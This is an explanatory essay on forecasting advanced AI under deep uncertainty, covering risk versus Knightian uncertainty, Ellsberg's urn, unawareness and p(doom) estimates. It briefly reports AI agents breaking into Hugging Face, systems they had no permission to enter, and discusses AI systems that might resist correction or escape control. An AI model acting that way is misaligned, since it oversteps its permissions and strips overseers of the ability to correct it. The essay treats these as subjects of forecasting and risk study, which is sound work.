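# Deep uncertainty about advanced AI, and whether testing can reduce it

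## The question and what is being forecast

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed human experts across most cognitive work, including systems not yet built. Forecasters disagree about when such systems will arrive, how they will behave and how they will affect jobs, security and institutions. They also disagree about whether anyone can answer these questions before the systems exist. Some think theory and careful forecasting can answer much in advance. Others think people can learn what an AI system does only by building and testing it. A third group expects neither method to provide answers before governments and companies have to decide. Much policy depends on who is right, because governments can't write rules for a danger before the system is built if they can learn about that danger only through testing.

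### Capability, behaviour and effects

Forecasts about AI concern capability, behaviour or effects, and much confusion comes from mixing the three. Capability is what a system can do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a model as having a capability if it would usually succeed at the task when it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. Behaviour is what a system tends to do, and researchers call these tendencies propensities. A model that can instruct somebody in making a biological weapon but refuses to do so has the capability without the propensity. Effects are what happens to people and institutions once a system exists and people use it.

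One concrete question about capability is whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by a given year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven mathematics problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert on a panel from industry, academia and policy gave a 60% chance that AI will do this for at least one problem by 2040. The median for 2030 was about 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

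On the forecasting site Metaculus, sixteen people predicted when an AI will gain unauthorised access to systems outside its designated environment (*When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems*, 2025). Their median date was 20 November 2028. They gave a 25% chance to a date before 8 April 2027 and a 25% chance to a date after January 2031.

One question about AI's effects is what share of American adults will have a job or be looking for one in 2050. The share is now 62%. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public for an all-things-considered forecast, and then for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. If AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts expect the share to fall to 55% by 2050,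 with AI responsible for about half of the drop, or some 10 million jobs. This design also let the researchers identify why the experts disagreed. Most of the disagreement came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve, so the experts would still disagree about 2050 even if they knew exactly how capable AI would become.

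*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between the date a capability first exists, the date it comes into wide use and the date society measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so past lags may be a poor guide.

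Forecast dates also depend on how the event is defined, so a date means little without that definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues review, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two descriptions that sound similar.

Behaviour has received less of this attention. The three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish do not include it, and the tools for measuring it are new. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a general set of propensities, each scored from −3 to +3. It builds on an earlier study whose scoring rubrics covered only four: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about.

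### How capable AI is in late 2026

Events have already overtaken two of the three sample questions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). Mathematicians using AI had already solved hundreds of other long-standing problems since September. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had still listed mathematics that needs novel insight and independent multi-day projects among the things most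 experts agreed AI could not do. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* treats this as a case of AIs taking offensive action independently, and it happened about nine months before the date by which Metaculus forecasters had given such an event a 25% chance. These events show that AI can prove theorems that defeated generations of mathematicians, and that AI agents sometimes break into systems they have no permission to enter. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out that we don't yet know whether the ability behind the Riemann proof extends far beyond mathematics and code. The effects on work and institutions are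 mostly still to come.

### What a probability means

"Probability" can mean a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is how often an outcome occurs in a run of similar cases. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses frequencies to measure capability. METR gives an AI agent more than a hundred software tasks and estimates the task length, in hours of a human expert's time, at which the agent succeeds at a given rate, such as 50% or 80%. A degree of belief is how confident a person is in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it can apply even to an event that could never repeat.

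A single forecast can use both meanings. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The 80% is a frequency, which anyone with the model and the tasks can check by counting successes, while the 50% is a degree of belief about a one-time event.

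A degree of belief starts with a prior, the probability a person assigns before seeing a particular piece of evidence. This is often based on past frequencies. Dan Mayland, a professional "superforecaster" (a forecaster with a record of exceptional accuracy), told the Forecasting Research Institute that he approached the Millennium Prize question by considering that the seven problems had been around for about a hundred years on average and mathematicians had solved one. That record suggests a low starting figure. Mayland then learned that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. How much to trust Hassabis became the biggest factor in Mayland's forecast. His final figure for 2030 was 40%, twice the panel's median.

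Changing a probability in the light of evidence is an update, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for it:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E the evidence, P(H) the prior, and P(H | E) the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% for a solution by 2030, and thinks Hassabis would make such a statement with probability 0.6 if a solution were coming by then and 0.2 if it were not. The overall probability of hearing the statement is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the updated probability of a solution is 0.12 / 0.28, or about 43%. The numbers are invented, and Mayland described no such calculation, but they show how one remark can double a forecast. A forecaster who thinks heads of AI companies make such statements whether or not a solution is coming would set the two probabilities equal and stay at 20%. Mayland suspected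 that other panellists had given the statement less weight, and some may never have seen it.

Forecasts also depend on the exact terms of the question. Mayland gave only a 2% probability for 2027, because the Clay institute's rules require a two-year wait after publication and general acceptance among mathematicians. The Riemann proof cannot meet the two-year requirement before late 2028. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the institute has not decided whether to award the prize at all. The forecasting question therefore remains formally open, although the capability already exists.

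Some uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which philosophers and statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, and some comes from chance in the process itself. Uncertainty about the Riemann hypothesis is epistemic, because the hypothesis was already either true or false when Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 and mathematicians still do not know which. The roll of a fair die involves chance, so a person can know everything relevant about the die and still not know the next number. AI systems involve both kinds of uncertainty. A model that succeeds at a task 80% of the time may fail on the next run by chance, but a person who does not know whether the rate is 80% or 30% can find out by running the task more times. Evidence can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but where the outcome depends on chance, it can only measure the odds. Not everyone accepts that a probability is available in every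 case. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty where no well-grounded probability exists, and of deep uncertainty where the people deciding cannot agree on how the world works.

### What building and testing involve

Bengio and colleagues describe the stages in which companies make an AI model. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward the outputs they want, alternating this with tests until the results satisfy them. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface,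 filters for harmful content, or tools that let it act on a computer.

Developers then release the system, which may mean using it inside the company, giving customers access, or publishing the weights for anyone to download. After release, they monitor its performance and update it. A company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall weights once they are public.

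In the dispute about uncertainty, "building" means the work up to the point where a complete system exists. "Testing" means observing that system, both in evaluations (structured tests of what it can do or tends to do) and in monitored use after release. Engineers choose the data, objective and rewards rather than writing a model's behaviour by hand, and training produces a system whose inner workings researchers still understand poorly. Engineers therefore cannot work out from the design alone what the finished model will do, which is much of the case for testing. However, a test gives direct evidence only about the system tested. Any conclusion about a stronger successor needs a further argument that the two are alike in the relevant way.

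### Three answers

The question is whether and how people can reduce their epistemic uncertainty about advanced AI before it exists. A person may well answer differently about its capability than about its behaviour or effects.

One answer is that theory and forecasting can reduce the uncertainty. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of the path from human-level to superhuman AI, grants that the future is unpredictable but recommends narrowing the uncertainty by mapping the possibilities, writing many concrete scenarios, studying advanced systems more closely, and improving benchmarks and forecasting methods. Sarma and colleagues find that some of the inputs to forecasts have real predictive value: trends in computing power (which follow from the economics of hardware), capital investment, and scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its computing power, size or data). These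 approaches all depend on regularities in today's systems persisting in later ones. They are also far more directly useful for forecasting capability than behaviour, and Sarma and colleagues concede that too few forecasts have resolved to show how reliable the field's methods are.

The second answer is that only building and testing AI systems can reduce the uncertainty. *Propensity Inference* (2026), an experimental study of language models' behaviour, lends this some support. Much of the discussion of catastrophic risk relies on theoretical arguments such as instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources. *Propensity Inference* calls these ideas "notoriously difficult to apply" to predictions of anything observable in a language model, and notes that experts disagree about how to apply them correctly. It proposes making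 the theories testable rather than abandoning them. People who fully accept the second answer tend to favour iterative deployment, in which companies release successively stronger systems and use what they learn from each to correct the next. That policy makes sense only if people can recover from the failures along the way.

According to the third answer, neither method will work soon enough. A person can believe that ten years of testing would settle a matter and still expect the important decisions to be made within two. Sarma and colleagues warn that the uncertainty may not resolve before consequential decisions have to be made. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Rapid progress makes this problem worse. In a survey that opened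 on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the length of the longest task that any AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The longest at the time was an hour and a half, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

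## Risk, Knightian uncertainty, deep uncertainty and unawareness

Forecasters can put a number on almost any question about AI, and panels have done so for task lengths, mathematics prizes and jobs in 2050. Some of these numbers are based on records of similar cases, and others only on judgement. Economists call the first situation risk and the second Knightian uncertainty. Planners and philosophers have named two harder situations, deep uncertainty, in which people disagree about how the world works, and unawareness, in which they have not thought of what might happen.

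### Knight's test

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. He reasoned that if every business knew the odds it faced, it would treat its losses as an ordinary cost, and competition would remove the profit. So he looked at how people arrive at odds. A gambler can calculate the odds of a fair die without throwing it. An insurer can't calculate the odds of a building burning down this way, but can count how many similar buildings burned in past years. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the situation is nearly unique and there are too few similar cases to count. The manufacturer has to rely on judgment, and Knight called the resulting number an estimate.

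Knight used the word "risk" for cases that someone can group with others like them to find out how often each outcome occurs, and "uncertainty" for cases where this is not possible. Economists now call the latter Knightian uncertainty, meaning that no well-grounded probability is available for the outcomes. Champagne makers face a risk. Some of their bottles burst, but the proportion is nearly constant, so they add the loss to the price as they do with wages. Fire insurers can likewise build losses into their premiums because they cover many building owners, none of whom could predict their own fire.

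This distinction differs from the one between lack of knowledge and chance. Suppose an urn holds three red balls for every black one. Someone who knows the ratio faces a risk, while someone who knows only that both colours are present does not know the odds. The draw is equally random for both.

Knight thought risk and uncertainty differ by degree, with "all gradations" between the extremes. No two buildings are exactly alike, so even fire statistics group together buildings that differ, and even the most unusual event resembles some other case. He also noticed that one can group a person's judgements instead of the events they concern. A forecasting organisation does this when it identifies superforecasters. The question of when some AI breakthrough will happen may be unique, but the person answering it has a record on hundreds of other questions. How informative that record is depends on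 whether skill at predicting elections or oil prices carries over to AI, and Knight likewise thought people trust a person's judgement mainly within a particular field.

Knight accepted that people assign probabilities to unique events and act on them, but he denied that these probabilities measure anything outside their minds. He called it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct.

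John Maynard Keynes went further in *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921, arguing that many probabilities are not numbers at all. A numerical probability requires a set of alternatives that exclude one another, cover every possibility and are equally likely, as with the faces of a die. Without such a set, a person may be able to say only that one event is more probable than another, and sometimes not even that. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) gave the examples of roulette, which is not uncertain in his sense, and the weather, which is only moderately so. But he saw no scientific basis for calculating probabilities about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, the obsolescence of a new invention or the social position of private wealth-owners in 1970. "We simply do not know," he wrote. War broke out two and a half years later,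 which shows that an event without a calculable probability need not be unlikely.

Knight treated uncertainty as what remains once people have measured the risks. *Risk and uncertainty* (Dow, 2019) explains that Keynes saw measurable risk as the special case, and uncertainty as normal and a matter of degree. Keynes added that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had calculated the risks.

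### Probabilities inferred from bets

The philosopher Frank Ramsey thought Keynes had mistaken probabilities that are hard to measure for probabilities that have no number. In his review *Mr Keynes on Probability* (1922), he compared Keynes to a surveyor who cannot see whether a mountain hidden in mist is taller than the others, and so gives it a "non-numerical height".

A few years later Ramsey proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the bets they will accept. Someone with a belief of 1/3 in an event, for example, would bet on it at odds of 2 to 1. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed the same idea independently. The method works for events that have never happened. A researcher can offer a forecaster a choice between $100 if AI systems can do all AI research by 2030 and $100 if a spinning wheel stops on its blue part. The researcher then changes the size of the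 blue part until the forecaster has no preference. If blue then covers 30% of the wheel, the forecaster's probability is 30%.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage turned the idea into a theorem based on seven conditions on a person's preferences. One is that the person can rank all the options consistently, so that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Another is the sure-thing principle, which says that if two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, the size of that shared payment should not affect which bet the person prefers. Savage proved that anyone who meets all seven conditions acts as if they had given every event a single probability and then chosen the option with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of how much they value each possible outcome. If all reasonable people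 choose this way, Knight's uncertainty becomes risk.

### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people do not choose this way, even after thinking it over. His best-known example is an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows.

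| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people in Ellsberg's audiences chose A over B, and most chose D over C. Both choices seem sensible, because A wins on exactly 30 balls and D on exactly 60, whereas nobody knows how many balls win for B or C.

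No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Let b be the person's probability for black. Red has probability 1/3, so yellow has 2/3 − b. Preferring A to B means that red is more probable than black:

1/3 > b

Bet D wins with probability 2/3. Bet C wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which is 1 − b. Preferring D to C therefore means:

2/3 > 1 − b, and so b > 1/3

The probability of black would have to be both below and above 1/3. A dislike of losing money cannot explain the choices either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing. The choices break the sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same if the ball is yellow, as do C and D, and without the yellow column the two pairs are identical.

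Ellsberg tried such choices on some of the leading theorists of the time. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu chose as Savage's conditions require. Others, including Savage himself, broke the conditions and kept their choices even after seeing that they had done so. Laboratory experiments from the 1960s onwards repeatedly found the same pattern, but how common it is depends on the experiment. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, used a smaller urn and looked for the point at which people became indifferent between the known and the unknown bets. They found that a dislike of unknown odds was only a secondary effect.

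Ellsberg suggested a rule that fits these choices. A person in this position has a best guess but little confidence in it, and so also gives some weight to the worst case. Suppose the best guess is 30 black balls and the two cases get equal weight. Bet B scores halfway between 1/3 and 0, or 1/6, which is less than the 1/3 for A. Bet C scores halfway between 2/3 and 1/3, or 1/2, which is less than the 2/3 for D. This person's belief about black is a range of probabilities from 0 to 2/3, which philosophers call an imprecise probability.

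Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, replied by adding a fair coin toss. Under one plan you take bet A on heads and bet D on tails, and under the other you take B on heads and C on tails. Somebody who prefers A to B and D to C ought to prefer the first plan. But for every colour in the table, both plans give a 50% chance of $100. People who make the usual choices therefore seem to prefer one of two identical gambles. Ellsberg answered that adding the coin changes the choice, because it removes the unknown odds that people were trying to avoid. His answer explains why people choose differently with and without the coin, but anyone who wants a consistent rule for all their decisions still has to explain why a coin toss should matter so much.

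### What the betting argument settles

The betting argument refutes the claim that people have no usable probabilities for unique events. A forecaster who gives consistent answers to enough questions about bets has stated probabilities, whether the subject is dice or AI. Knight conceded that a person facing a single isolated decision would act the same way on a measured probability as on a guess. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Ellsberg quotes, doubted for similar reasons that much is gained by separating the two.

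However, the argument does not show that the probabilities are well founded. Two forecasters can meet all of Savage's conditions while one gives a 5% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by 2030 and the other gives 90%. The theorem is about whether a person's choices are consistent with each other, which they can be even if the person has almost no evidence for their probabilities. Knight was asking what that evidence is. Savage acknowledged part of this problem when he wrote that his theory could not distinguish probabilities people feel sure of from those they do not.

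The theorem also applies only to people who accept its conditions, and some of Ellsberg's subjects rejected one of them on reflection. Defenders of the conditions warn that people whose odds break the rules of probability can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Ellsberg showed in his doctoral thesis that somebody who works with ranges of probability can avoid such bets. A more important limit for AI is that Savage's method starts from a list of the possible states of the world and can't account for important possibilities missing from that list.

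### Deep uncertainty

Knight and Savage wrote about one person and one decision. Governments and companies usually have to decide together with others who see the problem differently. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of very long-term policy, gave this situation its usual definition. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* sets it out in three parts. Deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on:

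- the model that describes how the main forces in a system relate to one another
- the probabilities of the key variables in it
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Deep uncertainty differs from Knightian uncertainty because it includes cases where people "cannot agree". Suppose ten economists each give a precise probability of mass unemployment, ranging from 2% to 80%. None of them need feel any Knightian uncertainty, but a minister who relies on them faces deep uncertainty. The experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed disagreed in this way, mainly over the model. The third part of the definition also covers disagreement about values. People might agree on exactly how many jobs AI will remove and still disagree about whether a society with little paid work would be good.

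A wrong model can spoil a forecast even when forecasters estimate every number in it carefully. Most passenger forecasts for the Channel Tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by ferry companies. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecast.

Warren Walker, a policy analyst, and his colleagues arranged the possibilities on a scale between complete certainty and total ignorance.

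| Level | What people know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The past is a good enough guide, and nobody needs to measure the doubt | Whether the post will come tomorrow |
| 2 | The probabilities of the possible outcomes | Which supermarket queue to join |
| 3 | A few plausible futures, but not their probabilities | Whether to keep an umbrella in the car |
| 4a | Many plausible futures, with some limits on their range | How climate change will affect a particular region |
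| 4b | Only that they do not know | An event that nothing in past experience pointed to |

The scale applies separately to outside events, the model of the system, its outcomes and the weight people give those outcomes. A planner can therefore be at Level 2 about next year's computing costs and at Level 4 about what people will do with the computers. Planners usually reserve "deep uncertainty" for Level 4, but the three-part definition, read literally, also covers Level 3, where probabilities are already missing.

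### Unawareness

In all the cases up to Level 4a, people know roughly what might happen. Unawareness means not having thought of some of the possible outcomes. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King use the term "radical uncertainty" for a condition that includes unawareness. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues apply Kay and King's idea to AI in *Dark Speculation* (2025). They say that in Knight's cases people can list the events but cannot give them probabilities, whereas with the most advanced AI people cannot even complete the list. Knight had noticed this problem but gave it only one sentence, in which he mentioned events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that one could hardly call it an error of judgement to miss them.

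Liver damage from a new drug is an example of a harm that is on the list of known possibilities. The drug's makers may not know how often it will happen, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it costs to treat, so regulators know what to look for. They lack only a probability, which a trial can provide. With unawareness, nobody has thought of the harm, so nobody knows which trial to run.

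Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. An event moves from the first group to the second when somebody describes it, even if it never occurs. The US government makes insurers do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but the insurers had to include it in their calculations. The exercise does not measure how many events remain unimagined.

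A forecaster can always add "something else" to a list of outcomes and give it a probability. A forecaster whose predictions have often failed for reasons they never considered has reason to make that probability large. But the causes, consequences and warning signs of "something else" are unknown, so its probability is little help in deciding what to prepare for.

### Stating beliefs about AI

These distinctions affect how people talk about AI. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes two habits that lead to misunderstanding. Some people follow what he calls inside-view norms and report what their own model of the world implies. Others follow Knightian norms and first adjust for flaws and gaps in their model that they cannot identify. Someone following Knightian norms may be unable to imagine any future in which humans and aliens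 cooperate, yet still put the chance at 10% or 30%, because imagination is a poor guide to that subject.

Two people with the same arguments in mind can therefore state very different numbers. Ngo saw this happen in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. When one side gives a 90% probability to an unprecedented event, the other stops discussing AI and starts discussing whether anybody could know that. Ngo advises speakers to describe their models instead, for example by saying they see very few ways for events to go well, and to say whether any number they give includes the adjustment.

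Ngo would base the size of the adjustment on evidence about the model, such as how long a person has studied the subject and how many of their predictions have come true. Ideally the person would then report three figures for a claim, such as 30% true, 50% false and 20% unknown. He admits that in practice people add the unknown part to whichever side does not carry the burden of proof, and that this is unprincipled. This claim's probability of being true would be 30% if its supporters had to prove it and 50% if its opponents had to disprove it.

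Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a series of posts in 2014 that Knightian uncertainty is nothing special. In his view, people who suspect that a model has gaps can treat this like any other doubt, by giving wider ranges, reserving some probability for explanations they haven't considered, and looking for more of them. Ngo is closer to this view than his terminology suggests. He agrees that people can reduce this kind of uncertainty and divide it into types, and he puts a number on it himself. One reader of Ngo's post thought "model error" would be a better name.

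In the comments below the post, one reader argued that a good model consists of parts that can fail visibly, so its owner can list the parts and say what each failure would look like. Another disagreed, replying that this misses the central case, in which the concepts themselves turn out to be wrong. People now ask how far an AI could "bootstrap", meaning improve itself, and that question may turn out to be as pointless as asking how heavy phlogiston is. Ngo similarly notes that someone wondering two hundred years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 could not have considered computer science.

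Soares's position holds up well for doubts about a model, because people can assign probabilities to those doubts and investigate them. It is weaker for missing concepts, where people can still assign a probability but don't know what to investigate. Doubt about a model also doesn't always make the outlook less alarming. Another of Ngo's readers wrote that being unable to predict when and how advanced AI will arrive made them more pessimistic, since it is hard to make something safe if you cannot predict even its basic features.

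### Five questions about AI

The rate at which an AI model makes a known kind of error in everyday use comes closest to Knight's example of champagne bottles. In a hypothetical case, a company checks two million answers and finds 400 with invented legal citations. The rate is 0.02%, and the company can budget for the complaints. This rate is useful for planning as long as next month's users ask roughly the same sorts of questions.

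Next year's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, falls between Knight's statistics and his estimates. Developers run each new model on many of the same tests, so forecasters can start from how fast scores have risen and how far earlier forecasts missed. But companies change their methods and spend more each time, so successive models are less alike than throws of a die. Such changes can upset a trend quickly, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel found when METR's measurements almost reached the panel's year-end forecast within weeks.

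There are no frequency data for estimating when AI will do all AI research, because this has never happened and earlier cases of automation, such as weaving or telephone exchanges, resemble it only loosely. People can still bet on the date, so they have probabilities in Ramsey's sense, but these are estimates in Knight's sense. The question also involves deep uncertainty, because researchers disagree about how to model research progress. Those who think new ideas are the main limit on progress will expect automated researchers to speed it up enormously, while those who think the limit is computing power will expect a much smaller effect.

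All three parts of deep uncertainty apply to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Experts disagree about whether capable systems will tend to resist correction, and therefore about how likely loss of control is. They also disagree about what would count as loss of control and how bad it would be. If people gradually hand most decisions to AI systems and are content with the results, some would call that a catastrophe and others would call it success. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone can defend a probability for the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

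A harm from AI that nobody has described is a case of unawareness. Nobody can give an example of one, because describing it makes it an ordinary uncertain event that others can look for and argue about.

### How questions change class

Any of these classifications can change as people learn more. In Ellsberg's urn, the uncertainty about black balls shrinks if people repeatedly draw a ball and put it back. If 450 of 900 draws are black, the urn almost certainly holds between about 42 and 48 black balls, and a bet on black becomes an ordinary risk. Knight thought that knowledge generally works this way, and listed better prediction and greater control over events among the means of reducing uncertainty.

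The threat of AI agents breaking into outside computer systems has already moved part of the way from unawareness to risk. At one time nobody had thought of it. Later, forecasters used their judgement to answer a Metaculus question about it, and with the Hugging Face break-in people observed it happening. If companies record enough of these incidents, along with how many times agents ran without one, insurers will be able to estimate a rate.

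A question can also move from measurable risk back to uncertainty. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, told Congress in October 2008 that he had found a flaw in his model of how the economy works, after the evidence had seemed to support it for forty years or more. Banks believed they had measured their risks, but their measurements depended on a model that was wrong. With AI, an ordinary product update can have this effect, because an error rate describes a particular model in a particular use. If the company replaces the model, or sells it to hospitals instead of law firms, it has to measure the error rate again.

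## Whether an unprecedented event can be given a probability

AI has never caused human extinction, and nobody would survive to check the forecasts if it did. People still give the event a probability, known in public debate as p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

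Two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the best-known case against using these numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) describes three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic: pointing to similar past cases, deducing the number from a theory, or asking for trust in the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for extinction by AI, and that governments should therefore ignore the estimates. They republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and said in a preface that newer estimates are no more rigorous.

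### Past cases and theories

A reference class is a set of similar past cases that forecasters use to estimate a probability, such as the buildings in Knight's fire insurance example. Two car insurers who choose different sets of drivers might get estimates 20% apart, which is still close enough to set a premium. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that the difference from car insurance is a matter of degree, because no event has a single correct reference class.

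An event can lack a precedent and still have a well-grounded probability. Nobody has recorded an asteroid destroying civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. The number of impacts falls in a regular way as their energy rises, so astronomers can extend the pattern to impacts larger than any they have seen. Researchers then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. This works because small and large impacts come from the same physical process.

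Extending a curve is much less reliable when people cause the events. The blogger titotal tried it in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, using data on 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. Deaths per attack follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending this curve to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years. But the data cover only a thousandfold range of deaths, and reaching extinction means extending the curve another ten-millionfold. If the curve bent down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower. Its slope also changed a good deal during the fifty years.

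The data for AI are worse, because AI has killed far fewer people than terrorists have, and people worry mainly about systems that do not exist yet. More data may come. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Harford suggests that we might learn something about the larger risks from smaller losses like these. We could do so only if both had the same causes. A record of errors in power grids and hospitals would give us little evidence about an AI system that resists human control.

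A forecaster with a reliable theory would not need past cases. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far less reliable than anything in asteroid physics, and it does not address loss of control. Other analysts split the risk into steps and estimate the probability of each, but most of these estimates also rely on judgement.

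Defenders of forecasting reply that governments have always had to deal with risks that lack good reference classes. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet officials have to judge whether a given move would make another more likely. They also point out that forecasters can respond sensibly to evidence even without a clear reference class. The combined Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This answers the claim that a forecaster needs a close precedent, although these forecasters had new evidence each week from troop movements, and countries have invaded their neighbours many times.

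### What the panels have estimated

The largest attempt to settle the matter by judgement was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate. They forecast the risks, exchanged arguments and could win money for persuading others. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were as follows:

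| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The two medians differ by a factor of eight, and the AI experts' 75th-percentile forecast was at least a hundred times the superforecasters' 25th-percentile forecast. Months of argument did not bring the groups into agreement, and "few minds were changed" even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of an embarrassing result, and no result was due for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short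 term.

The institute then asked concerned and sceptical forecasters to work together to find questions whose answers would change their minds. The two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the answer to one of the best questions they found that would be settled by 2030 would, on average, narrow that gap by about one point.

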